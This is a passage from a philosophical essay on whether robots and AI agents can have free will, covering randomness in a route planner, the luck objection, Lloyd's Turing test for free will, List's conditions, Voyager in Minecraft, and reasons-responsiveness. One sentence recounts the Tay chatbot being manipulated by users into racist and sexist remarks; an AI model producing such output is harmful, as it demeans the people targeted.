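The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, the robot takes the canal path if the number is below 0.67, the high street if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the hill if it is higher. A draw of 0.75 sends it down the high street, but at T = 0.5 the same draw would send it along the canal. If a formula supplies the numbers, and the engineers fix the seed and replay the same sensor data, the robot will take the same routes in the same order every time. If the noise chip supplies them, the routes may differ even when the sensor data are the same.

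It would be strange to call the robot freer at the higher temperature just because its choices vary more. As T rises, the three probabilities approach one third each, so by that measure the robot would be freest when its assessment of the routes made no difference to where it went. Replacing the formula with the chip leaves the scores, the probabilities and the goal unchanged, and someone who watched the robot for a year probably could not tell which it was using. But incompatibilists think it matters that the chip leaves all three routes possible each morning, given everything that has happened before, whereas the formula leaves only one if the rest of the world is deterministic too.

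### Why free choice might need indeterminism

One standard way of arguing for incompatibilism has three premises:

1. An agent chooses freely only if she could have chosen otherwise.
2. She could have chosen otherwise only if another choice was possible given the laws of nature and the past exactly as it was.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together leave only one choice possible.

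It follows that if determinism is true, nobody chooses freely.

The last premise applies the definition of determinism, so the dispute is about the other two. Incompatibilists often support their reading of "could have chosen otherwise" with a principle about what is up to an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a version on which, if it is not up to me whether an event occurs, and not up to me whether I act in a certain way if it does, then it is not up to me whether I act in that way. Nobody now alive had any say in the state of the world a thousand years ago, or in what follows from that state by the laws of nature. If determinism is true, this morning's decisions follow from it, so on this principle they were not up to the people who made them. The robot with the formula has a similar problem on a smaller scale,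 since it had no say in its seed or in the rule that turns draws into routes.

Some compatibilists reject the first premise and hold that a person can choose freely without being able to choose otherwise. List accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because he thinks what an agent could do is a question about the agent, not its circuits or neurons. He cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

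Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that free choice requires indeterminism. A roulette wheel driven by a quantum chip would be indeterministic, but nobody thinks it chooses where the ball lands.

### The luck objection

When physicists developed quantum mechanics in the 1920s, some hoped that it would make room for free will. Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recounts that Arthur Eddington declared in 1928 that physics was no longer committed to deterministic law, and that science therefore no longer gave grounds for opposing free will. Arthur Compton imagined a "massive switch amplifier" that would enlarge tiny quantum fluctuations until they could affect the brain, which is roughly how the robot's noise chip works. According to Lloyd, both men later backtracked because randomness did not obviously help. He points out that when people toss a coin because they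 can't make up their minds, the coin determines the outcome instead of them.

Philosophers have developed this worry into the luck objection. Suppose a clerk decides to steal from the till. If there was a chance at that moment that he would decide not to, then there is a possible world exactly like ours up to the decision in which he leaves the money alone. Nothing about the clerk or the rest of the world before the decision explains the difference. The difference is therefore a matter of luck, and the clerk can't be responsible for a decision that luck settled. Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, states the objection in terms of control: if an agent's own states do not determine whether an action occurs, the agent does not control whether it occurs.

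The objection is especially clear in the robot's case. Two runs at T = 1 could be identical, with the same map, scores and goal, until the chip gives a reading of 0.60 in one and 0.75 in the other. The robot would then take the canal path in the first run and the high street in the second. Its own states would fix the odds of each route but not which one it took.

Anyone who accepts both the luck objection and the argument for incompatibilism must conclude that determinism would rule out free will and that indeterminism would not supply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "impossibilism" for the conclusion that beings like us could not have free will either way. If impossibilists are right, lacking free will does not distinguish robots from humans.

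### Where libertarians put the chance

Libertarians need to place chance where it opens up alternatives without taking control away. Alfred Mele has developed in detail a proposal that puts the chance before the decision, though he does not require all free decisions to fit it. While a person deliberates, it may be undetermined which of her beliefs come to mind. The beliefs that do come to mind lead her to a judgement about what is best, and that judgement can determine her decision. She keeps what Mele calls "proximal control", because her judgement directly causes what she does. She also has "ultimate control", because no earlier conditions outside her were sufficient to produce the decision.

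An engineer could build something similar. The noise chip would affect only which stored facts the planner retrieves in the time available, such as the Saturday market or the school crossing. The planner would then score the routes and take the best. This is an improvement on drawing lots at the end because the robot would never take a route that it had scored below another.

But Mele's proposal is hard to reconcile with incompatibilism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is not up to the person which beliefs come to mind, nor is it up to her that those beliefs lead to the decision they do. The principle that incompatibilists use against determinism then implies that her decision isn't up to her either. Someone who rejects the principle to save the proposal loses a major reason for requiring indeterminism.

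Other libertarians place the chance in the making of the decision itself. Christopher Franklin replies to the luck objection that the clerk's reasons account for whatever he does. If he steals, his desire for money raised the probability of that decision and caused it without determining it, and if he doesn't, his desire to act rightly did the same for the decision not to steal. This reply doesn't explain enough in the robot's case. The high street's score of 1 explains why the robot had a 0.24 chance of going that way, but hardly explains why it went that way rather than along the canal, which had scored higher.

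Robert Kane tries to give the agent a more active part. He argues that when a person is torn between duty and temptation, she makes an effort of will whose strength is indeterminate, somewhat as a particle's position can be, so the outcome is open until she chooses. He later proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one towards each option, so whichever she chooses, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. He compares her to a man who hits a glass table, meaning to break it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will shatter, the man may well be responsible if it does.

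Critics reply that the man is responsible because he struck the table freely, so Kane still has to explain what makes the efforts free. They also doubt that it is rational to try to make two incompatible choices at once. The robot fits Kane's account even less well than the clerk does. It has competing scores, but it isn't trying to take the canal path when the chip sends it up the hill. A machine would need something like conflicting motives for the account to apply to it.

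Mele's other reply appeals to a person's history. Our past actions shape our characters, which affect how likely we are to act in certain ways now. Responsibility can build up from very small beginnings. Mele thinks a young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance until then that he would take it. A robot that learns also shapes its later probabilities, since each delivery changes its scores. But Mele's reply assumes that the child already deserves a little credit, and it doesn't settle whether the robot deserved any on its first delivery.

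Even if chance does no harm, libertarians must also explain how it gives the clerk more control than he would have had if his reasons had determined his decision. Kane answers that an undetermined agent can exercise her control in either of two ways, whereas a determined agent can exercise hers in only one. Other libertarians hold that the agent herself, not any event in her, causes a free decision. If they are right, no source of noise could make a robot's decisions free, because noise is just another event.

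### Lloyd's Turing test for free will

Lloyd thinks computation explains more about the feeling of freedom than quantum physics does. We usually don't know what we will decide until we decide it, and he argues that any sufficiently capable decision-maker would be in this position even if it were completely deterministic. He assumes that decision-makers, or "deciders", obey the laws of physics, and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. For simplicity, he considers only yes-or-no questions.

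He starts from Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). It follows that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary decider will ever reach a decision, let alone which one.

Real deciders have limited time, so Lloyd also considers a decider with a time limit, whose silence at the end counts as "no". Its decisions are computable, because a forecaster can simulate it until time runs out. But no general forecaster can always finish within the decider's own limit. If one could, an engineer could use it to build a contrary decider that takes a description of any decider, forecasts how that decider would answer when given its own description, and gives the opposite answer. Reversing the answer takes almost no time, so the contrary decider would also finish within the limit.

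When the contrary decider is given a description of itself, it answers "no" if the forecast is "yes" and "yes" if the forecast is "no". The forecast is wrong either way, so no such forecaster can exist. A slower forecaster is possible, and Lloyd notes that a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the time limit is enough. A forecast for a decider with a limit of a thousand steps might therefore take about a million.

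Lloyd concludes that simulating oneself deciding takes more computation than deciding. His proof supports a more limited claim, that no method can forecast every decision faster than the decider makes it. Many individual decisions are easy to forecast. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd used to study the menu, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos his wife had known he would order. The robot's choice among three routes is also easy to forecast, since anyone with the scores, the temperature and the next pseudo-random number can quickly calculate it. The proof also counts computational steps rather than seconds, so a company with a faster computer could run a copy of the robot's planner on the same data and know the route before the robot did.

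So a deterministic machine can be unable, in general, to foresee its own decisions, and adding a random element would not remove this limit. Lloyd turns this into a test that a decider gives itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

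According to Lloyd, a decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat is a decider, but it fails the test because it has only two internal states and can't model anything, including itself. Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system seems to meet all the criteria. It decides which programs run and when, allocates memory to itself as well as to them, and can't in general know the results of its decisions without working through them. He does not require it to be conscious.

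The test concerns whether a decider would believe itself free, and Lloyd leaves open whether that belief would be true. He says that a compatibilist can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take them to explain the illusion of free will. *Some considerations on Determinism and Free Will* (2019) adopts the second reading, arguing that a deterministic but complex system has the illusion of choosing freely because it cannot foresee its future choices.

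It is less clear that the operating system would believe it was free. A system that cannot predict its own decisions could come to believe this only if it had beliefs about itself and some idea of what a free choice is. Keeping a record of its own memory use falls well short of that. The right answers would not prove much to anyone else either, because, as Lloyd admits, a programmer could wire a very simple machine to answer yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions.

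### Predictable agents and unpredictable machines

Bertolini pointed out that weak autonomy and unpredictability can each occur without the other, and List also separates free will from unpredictability. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know what he likes. He argues that he still faces a choice each time, and that people are often predictable because they choose for reasons that others understand. He therefore rejects unpredictability as a criterion of free will in AI systems, though several writers have connected the two. He also thinks it is a mistake to look for indeterministic algorithms.

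The drink example is much better evidence that free will doesn't require unpredictability than that it doesn't require indeterminism. A libertarian can agree that List's friends predict him reliably and add that there was always a tiny chance that he would order wine. Similarly, a robot with a noise chip and a very low temperature would take the canal path on almost every delivery, although nothing guaranteed it. To show that free will doesn't require indeterministic algorithms, List has to rely on his account of alternatives. But if the drink example succeeds, a robot needn't behave erratically to be free, and the neighbour who watched it take two different streets learned very little about whether it could choose.

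### Trust against freedom

People have a reason to want less non-determinism in a robot that makes ethical choices. Suppose the rescue robot's engineers replaced its fixed rule with the grocery robot's method of picking a route, so that it usually entered the fuller room but sometimes, because of a random number from a chip, entered the other. Hardly anyone would think this made it a better moral agent. Choosing by chance might be fair if the rooms were equally crowded, but here the robot would sometimes save fewer people without a good reason.

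In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that people will trust autonomous robots only if they know which ethical principles the robots apply and the robots apply them deterministically and predictably. To trust them, people also need good experience of the robots' decisions and an explanation afterwards. A robot might correctly work out that an odd-looking action would do the most good, but people who couldn't follow its reasoning might wrongly judge the action unethical.

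Robots that learn are harder to trust because their behaviour is hard to predict. Alaieri and Vellino give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted to what its Twitter followers wrote, until some of them manipulated it into making racist and sexist remarks. They also mention AlphaGo, which played the board game Go against the champion Lee Se-dol and made both errors and brilliant moves that its developers found hard to explain. Yet they think learning makes a robot a better candidate for responsibility, since a robot is responsible only where humans have not deterministically programmed its choice.

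Bertolini requires free actions to be undetermined, which sharpens the conflict. A robot programmed so that it could not harm people, or so that its decisions were always moral by human standards, would be determined in its behaviour and therefore, in his view, a mere tool. If he is right, a robot that applied its ethical principles as Alaieri and Vellino recommend would have to give up non-determinism to show ethical choice, though both are marks of strong autonomy.

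Part of the conflict comes from treating determinism and predictability as the same thing. A trained neural network can always give the same output for the same input and still behave in ways its builders can't predict, so determinism alone would not make a robot trustworthy. A robot with a little noise in its route planner could deserve trust if the noise never affected its principles. Alaieri and Vellino propose a broadly similar hybrid, in which fixed rules would predictably prevent catastrophic failures while the robot learned new principles from experience. The grocery robot might have a rule that excludes the high street when children are leaving school, however well that route has scored, while it continues to learn about the rest.

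We also trust people partly because we can predict them, and we don't usually think a friend who would certainly return a lost wallet is less free than one who might keep it. Compatibilists can therefore accept a robot that always applies its principles. Kane can too, because he allows that a free decision may follow inevitably from a person's character, provided that her own earlier undetermined choices helped form that character. A robot that met this condition could keep to its principles every time, but it must once have been able to choose worse ones, and people would have had to trust it then.

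## Intention, alternatives and control

A courier who steps off the kerb to cross the road is acting, but one who slips off it is not, though her foot may follow the same path. Adding chance to the grocery robot's route planner did not show whether the robot's movements are more like the step or the slip. Many philosophers of action look for the difference between the two in what caused the movement.

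### Acting for a reason

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson asked how an agent's reason for an action relates to the action it explains. Hieronymi (2011) returns to this question in *Reasons for Action*. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a summary of the paper, divides his answer into two claims. The first is that an agent's reason consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a wish to light the room, and a belief that her action is of that kind, such as the belief that flipping this switch will light it. Davidson calls this pair a primary reason. The second is that primary reasons cause the actions they explain.

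Suppose she flips the switch to turn on the light and, without knowing it, also alerts a burglar. The same movement of her hand does both, but only turning on the light is intentional, because she has a primary reason to do that and none to alert the burglar.

The claim about causes explains what it means to act because of a reason. A courier may have two reasons to take the canal path: it is shorter, and her friend sells coffee there. If she is late and takes it because it is shorter, the coffee is still a reason to take the path, but she didn't act on it. Davidson thought that only causation could distinguish the reason someone acted on from the others she had, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causalism, the family of theories that followed, as possibly the most widely accepted view of intentional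 action.

Davidson saw that causation by the right states is still not quite enough to make an action intentional. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify the right way for reasons to cause actions using only belief, desire and cause. A robot could have a similar accident if its planner selected putting down a bag of groceries, but the calculation overheated the processor, which cut power to the gripper and made it drop the bag.

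When the grocery robot turns left at an ordinary junction, its states are arranged like a primary reason. It stores an address, its map represents the left turn as a way there, and together these cause it to turn left. Sceptics deny that such states are really the robot's beliefs and desires. *Machine Intentions* puts their arguments into a common form: an original agent must have some property, no machine can have it, and so no machine can be an original agent. That property might be the ability to form intentions, if machines have only the intentions that their designers' ambitions confer on them. The sceptic then has to show that a state that came from a designer can't now work as the machine's own intention, and the state's origin alone does not show this.

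### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from what he called the intentional stance. Taking this stance means crediting something with goals and beliefs and working out what it would be sensible for it to do given both. A customer who knows that the robot is bound for Mill Lane, and that it has just registered the bridge as closed, can predict in this way that it will arrive from the north. To make the same prediction from the physical stance, she would have to follow the electricity through the robot's circuits.

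List thinks this makes agency seem to depend on the observer. He keeps Dennett's method but treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, especially when we can't explain the system well without them. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that its holder can drive but isn't what the ability consists in. List's version therefore allows that a system could be richly predictable as an agent without being one, which Dennett's definition rules out.

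A critic might say that the robot's "goals" are a convenient fiction because an algorithm produces all of its behavior. List replies that a voter is also a biophysical system in which neurons fire, but it is still true that she went to the polling station to vote. A single system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. Engineers describe a computer as electricity in microchips for some purposes and as running software for others, and they could not do their work without the software description.

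### List's three conditions

List holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

1. **Intentional agency:** it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action that it could take.
3. **Causal control:** its own intentional states make the difference to what it does.

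He takes these from ordinary practice. A judge deciding whether someone signed a contract freely asks whether the signer was sleepwalking, drunk or acting under a compulsion. Nobody can break the laws of nature or control everything that formed their character, so the judge doesn't require either.

List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about, or rankings of several such states. These minimal definitions make it easy to see how a machine could have both, but they don't show that any particular machine does. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, may contradict itself from one conversation to another, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that predicting text well might require an accurate picture of the world,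 so training for prediction could produce belief-like states as a by-product. Levinstein and Herrmann think that whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

List thinks that when we explain what an intentional agent does, we assume it had alternatives. To explain why someone voted Green, we assume that she could have voted for several parties, that she compared them according to what she wanted, and that she chose on that basis. Without those options, there would be no choice for her preferences to explain. People often ask similar questions about machines, such as why a self-driving car drove through the junction rather than stopping.

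### How a deterministic robot could have two options

This argument seems to conflict with determinism, under which the robot can do only one thing next. List replies that what is possible depends on what we hold fixed, which a very small model can illustrate.

Suppose the grocery robot reaches a fork where both routes to the address are equally long. The robot and its surroundings can be in one of two physical states, p₁ and p₂, which differ only in a memory cell that records thousandths of a second. Given the physical laws and the software, p₁ leads to a left turn and p₂ to a right turn.

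| Physical state | The same state, described as an agent's | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | wants to reach Mill Lane, believes both ways are equally long | left |
| p₂ | wants to reach Mill Lane, believes both ways are equally long | right |

The robot must turn left if it is in physical state p₁ and right if it is in p₂. But a description of the robot as an agent includes its goals and beliefs and omits the memory cell, so p₁ and p₂ count as the same state, A. Both turns are therefore possible given A, since some physical states that count as A lead left and others lead right.

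For any physical state p, let f(p) be the physical state that follows it and s(p) the agent-level state it amounts to. The outcomes possible in an agent-level state A are the values of s(f(p)) for all p such that s(p) = A. In the model, these include both "left" and "right", even though f gives exactly one result for each physical state. The system is therefore physically deterministic but indeterministic at the agent level. List can therefore reply to incompatibilists that, when the question is about an agent, the relevant past is the past as described at the agent level.

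The model relies on a tie between the two ways. If the left way is shorter and the software always takes the shorter way, then every physical state in which the robot "believes left is shorter" leads left, and the right turn is no longer possible even at the agent's level. List's discussion of Martin Luther suggests how he might respond. Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. Dennett accepted this and concluded that a free choice doesn't need alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

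This is plausible for Luther because people sometimes abandon their values. Davidson also held that no strict laws connect one mental state to another, and if he was right, even a settled conviction doesn't guarantee what someone will do. But a route planner that always takes the shortest way follows such a law. Its software may compare turning right with turning left before choosing left, so an explanation of what the robot did would include the right turn among its options, but nothing in the robot could lead it to turn right while it believed the left was shorter. List has to either accept that appearing among the options is enough for having an alternative, or deny that perfectly reliable optimisers have alternatives, in which case a robot would lose alternatives by becoming better at its job.

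### Whether the alternatives are only ignorance

An incompatibilist will object that the two possibilities at the fork reflect only ignorance. Players do not know which of six faces a die in a closed cup will show, but if physics is deterministic, the die's position and motion already determine the result. Describing it vaguely as "a shaken die" does not make more than one result possible. Describing the robot as being in state A seems vague in the same way, since anyone who read the memory cell would know which way the robot would turn.

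List answers that agent-level possibilities depend on the level of description, not on how much someone knows. An observer could know all of the robot's goals and beliefs and still find both turns possible. The reading of the memory cell belongs to the physical description, which doesn't treat the robot as an agent with options, so it isn't a belief or goal that she overlooked. List adds that if our best explanation of a system presents it as an agent choosing between alternatives, underlying deterministic processes are as irrelevant to whether it has those alternatives as they are to whether it has beliefs.

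With this answer, List rebuts the charge that the observer is missing something about the agent. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks that freedom requires an open future given *all* the facts, and List doesn't claim to show that the future is open in that sense. The die also raises another problem for him. It too has six possible outcomes when described coarsely, and nobody thinks it chooses among them. So a coarse description can supply alternatives to almost anything, but they amount to choices only if the thing that has them is an agent. List's theory therefore depends mostly on intentional agency.

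### Control as making a difference

An agent with options might still have no influence over which one it takes, like a passenger with a toy steering wheel. List therefore requires causal control, which he explains with two conditional statements. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention is the difference-making cause if she wouldn't have raised her arm without it and would have raised it in other, similar circumstances in which she had that intention.

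The exact state of his brain fails the first of these requirements. If one irrelevant molecule had been elsewhere, his brain would not have been in that exact state, but he would still have voted yes and raised his arm. The brain state was enough to produce the movement, but the movement didn't depend on its details. Similarly, the robot's turn towards Mill Lane doesn't depend on the precise charge in each transistor. If it had set out for Mill Lane on a colder day with a lower battery, it would still have turned left, but if its stored destination had been Castle Street, it would have gone the other way. The destination is what List, following John Campbell and Adina Roskies, calls a control variable, meaning that changing it systematically changes the outcome.

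At the fork with two equal routes, alternatives and control conflict. Because p₁ and p₂ are the same state at the agent's level, the robot's goal and beliefs cannot determine whether it turns left or right. If anything does, it must be an intention that forms a moment later, to go left in one case and right in the other. That intention can control the turn, but nothing about the robot as an agent explains why it formed this intention and not the other, so the luck objection returns even without physical chance. If the robot prefers one route, that preference explains the turn, but then its alternatives are of the doubtful kind that Luther's choice was meant to illustrate. List's theory may survive this problem, since people face the same combination of ties and preferences. But the problem does suggest that it is harder to have open options and also control which one you take than a checklist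 implies.

### Voyager and Spitenik

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, has applied List's conditions to two machines and concluded that both meet them. One is Voyager, a software agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. In his abstract, which appears in Ethical Psychology's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he claims that the only viable way to explain their behaviour involves postulating that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will.

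Voyager (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) is a software agent that plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed end goal in which players explore a landscape, gather materials and make tools. Its makers prompted GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 receives a list of what the agent is carrying, where it is, and which tasks it has completed or failed, and proposes the next task. It then writes a short program for the task and revises it after each run, using error messages and reports from the game. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager saves the program in a library for later use. If four rounds of revision fail, GPT-4 proposes a different task.

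Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. Its makers set the temperature to 0 except when GPT-4 was proposing tasks, when they used 0.1 to encourage variety. Voyager's choices therefore involved very little randomness, though List would regard that as irrelevant.

One small episode is a good test of Martela's claim that we need goals to explain what Voyager does. GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe" and received an error message that the game contains no such item. The next version crafted a wooden axe. From the intentional stance, Voyager wanted an axe, had a false belief about which kinds exist, and corrected it. An engineer could correctly say that the software inserts error messages into the next prompt and GPT-4 then generates new code, but this doesn't explain why the new code was for a wooden axe rather than a bucket.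 To explain that without mentioning what the program was for, the engineer would have to trace an enormous amount of arithmetic inside GPT-4.

Voyager also shows evidence of causal control. Wang and colleagues moved it to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. It completed each task in all three attempts. What Voyager made changed with the task but not with the terrain, as List's two conditionals require.

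Martela is on weaker ground when he moves from explaining Voyager well to saying that it has intentions. GPT-4 learned from a great deal of human writing, and one can often predict its output by asking what a sensible player would do next. That would be so even if it were imitating players' plans without having any. (List's realism makes the gap more visible, because he treats successful explanation as evidence that further findings about the machine could outweigh.)

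More recent agents need less scaffolding. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents, each driven by Google's general-purpose coding agent, that received a single paragraph of instructions about the game. The instructions set the objective of killing the Ender Dragon and left the agents to work out what to do and in what order, without human input during the run. Each agent acted by writing short programs, which ran for a median of 33.5 seconds, and reading the text that came back. Someone could surely predict such an agent's next hour better by asking what it still needs to kill the dragon than by studying the network's weights. The case for treating these agents as choosing between means is stronger than it is for Voyager.

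List describes Martela's approach as broadly consistent with his own. Unlike Martela, though, he sets out what free will in a machine would require without claiming that current systems already have it. He also objects to the word "functional". Martela grants that Voyager and Spitenik may lack "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List thinks this makes functional free will sound like a lesser version of the real thing. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, in humans as much as in machines, so a machine with free will would not lack a physical kind that humans have.

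Formosa and colleagues reject the verdict on current systems, arguing that these systems lack genuine agency because they operate strictly within pre-programmed objectives. Nobody programmed the wooden axe into Voyager, but like the social robot's memory games, it served a goal that people had supplied. Sven Nyholm, whom List discusses, similarly thinks that people initiate and manage what such machines do, so we should speak of collaborations between humans and robots. List replies that a machine that waits for instructions may still exercise free will once it is at work, and compares it to a hibernating animal whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long period and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined beforehand. Both replies concern how the machine pursues its task and don't address where the task came from.

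*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a structural ambiguity in List's framework and proposes three levels in its place: functional autonomy, strong free will and moral responsibility. It draws partly on Kane's requirement that a free agent be the ultimate origin of some of its choices. List already separates free will from responsibility, and according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela agrees that free will is not sufficient for responsibility. Strong free will remains in dispute. If it requires ultimate origination, a robot might pass List's test and still lack it.

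### Control without alternatives

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a theory of responsibility on which control doesn't require alternatives. One motivation is a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose an accomplice has secretly put a device in the brain of the clerk who is tempted to rob the till. If the clerk were about to decide against stealing, the device would detect this and make him steal. But he decides to steal because he wants the money, and the device never intervenes. He could not have avoided stealing, yet he seems just as much to blame as he would be without the device.

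Defenders of alternatives reply that the device needs some sign of what the clerk is about to decide. If the sign guarantees his decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist won't agree that he is to blame. If it doesn't, he could still have decided otherwise, at least for an instant before the device took over. Philosophers still dispute these replies. Robots make such examples less outlandish. A delivery robot might have an emergency brake that engages whenever the planner fails to stop for a pedestrian. When the planner stops in time, the brake remains idle, but the robot still could not have driven on. The idle brake does not seem to reduce whatever control the planner has over stopping.

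Fischer and Ravizza look for control in the process that actually led to the action. According to Battaglia, they hold that a responsible person has guidance control, which requires that the process be her own and respond moderately well to reasons. A process is moderately responsive if the person recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, and if in at least some circumstances the same process would lead her to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A weak-willed clerk who steals from the till can therefore count as responsive if he would leave it alone when a policeman was watching, but someone whose compulsion would make him steal however many policemen were watching cannot.

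Testers could check a robot's responsiveness to reasons by keeping its software and learned weights fixed and changing the reasons. Suppose the grocery robot is carrying a customer's shopping along the canal path. In successive trials, the customer cancels the order, ice covers the path, a child falls into the water, and the robot receives good evidence that the shopping is stolen. As a control, the testers change things that give no reason to act differently, such as the colour of the railings. A responsive robot should change course or call for help in the trials where it has reason to, and should ignore the railings.

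It would also have to respond consistently to similar reasons. If it stops for a child in the water, it should also stop for an adult, without its engineers having listed both. Otherwise "child in water" might be only a trigger, like the temperature that switches on a boiler. The grocery robot as first described would probably respond to the ice, since it can plan around obstacles, but it would have made the same delivery with stolen groceries. It responds to a narrow range of practical reasons and to no moral ones. *The Embodied Hijack* makes a stronger claim about conversational language models: they lack reasons-responsiveness "in core sense" but simulate some of its surface features. Any test that relies only on a machine's behaviour will have trouble distinguishing reasons-responsiveness from a simulation of it.

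Battaglia thinks that autonomous systems can't properly meet either condition of guidance control. On her reading, responding to reasons belongs to a relationship between people who demand justifications from one another, and making a process one's own involves understanding how one's actions come about and accepting responsibility for them. She draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means undertaking a commitment that others may challenge, and on Stephen Darwall, who holds that moral obligations arise from demands that people have the standing to make of each other. In her view, a machine processes inputs and produces outputs, but it doesn't undertake commitments and can't recognise anyone as a moral equal.

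This argument is convincing about the grocery robot but less so as a claim about every possible machine. Battaglia's examples of what machines lack include answering challenges and changing position as a result. A machine that could talk might do something like this. She would call it simulated, but she doesn't say what a machine would have to do, or be, for it to count as real. A promise is a commitment partly because it constrains what the speaker does later and because she accepts correction if she breaks it. Engineers could try to build a robot whose promises worked this way. If they succeeded and Battaglia still refused to call the robot accountable, her objection would seem to rest on something other than responsiveness to reasons, perhaps consciousness or the capacity to feel remorse.

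### A thermostat, a vacuum cleaner and a very large table

A theory of agency that applied to everything would be useless, so simple machines are an obvious test. Dennett's own example was the thermostat, which can be said to "want" the room at 20 degrees, "believe" that it is 18, and "choose" to turn on the heating. The word "voluminously" in his definition helps exclude the thermostat, because the intentional stance yields only one dull prediction about it. List excludes it more firmly. He attributes free will only where viewing a system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, and describing the thermostat as a mechanical switch is just as good an explanation and simpler. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the thermostat fails because it responds to temperature but could not recognise any other reason, such as the cost of gas.

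List says the same about a chess computer, though this case is more awkward. One can describe the computer without mentioning choice, as a system that passes from each board position to a unique next one. But specifying the next position may require mentioning the function the program uses to rank moves, and List concedes that someone might then argue that this description still relies on the vocabulary of choice. A sceptic about the exclusion could add that, in practice, few people can predict a strong chess program's moves without asking what would be good for its side.

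A robot vacuum cleaner falls somewhere between the two. A cheap one that turns at an angle whenever it hits a wall has no goals worth mentioning, with or without a quantum chip. A better one maps the rooms, cleans them in order and returns to its dock when its battery runs low. Its owner will say that it went back because it needed charging. An engineer with the code can explain the same behaviour by listing a few modes and the conditions for switching between them. List's standard seems to give different answers for the owner and the engineer. He also suggests that a system might qualify if its complexity made other explanations practically infeasible, but a vacuum cleaner shouldn't gain free will because its documentation was lost. List can avoid this result because he is a realist: losing the documentation changes our evidence about the machine, not its capacities. But he then needs to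 explain what those capacities are, apart from their usefulness in explanations.

The hardest case is a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by consulting a list. Programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds the entry that matches the whole conversation so far and prints the reply stored there. If a person could say any of a thousand things at each of twenty turns, the last reply alone would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody could build such a machine, but its answers would be as good as a person's, and if the entries contained motor commands instead of sentences, a robot could act on them.

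The table meets Dennett's definition, because the intentional stance would usefully predict a great many of its replies. He could answer that an impossible machine doesn't threaten a practical method, or that the intelligence we detect is the programmers'. But his definition has no condition about who did the thinking. Martela's test has the same difficulty. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he argues that we can judge free will only from the outside because we can't observe anything "from the inside". From the outside, the table is exactly like the person whose conversation it reproduces.

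List's account offers a better reply, though he doesn't discuss the case. Suppose someone tells a woman that the bridge is closed. Her new belief affects what she says about the bus, her sister's visit and when she needs to leave. If she lost the belief, all these answers would change together. The table has a separate entry for each conversation, so altering one entry changes only one reply. It contains nothing that could be the control variable for the whole pattern. Grouping all the entries that a believer in the closed bridge would produce, and calling the group a belief, would only restate the replies that the belief was supposed to explain. The table therefore appears to fail the condition of causal control, and probably that of intentional agency as well.

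For Fischer and Ravizza, the verdict depends on what counts as the process behind an action. If the process is the whole table, the machine responds to any reason the programmers thought of. If it is only the entry the machine used, the reply would have been the same whatever the reasons were. They could avoid this problem by invoking their requirement that the process be the agent's own, since the table has never come to regard its replies as its own doing.

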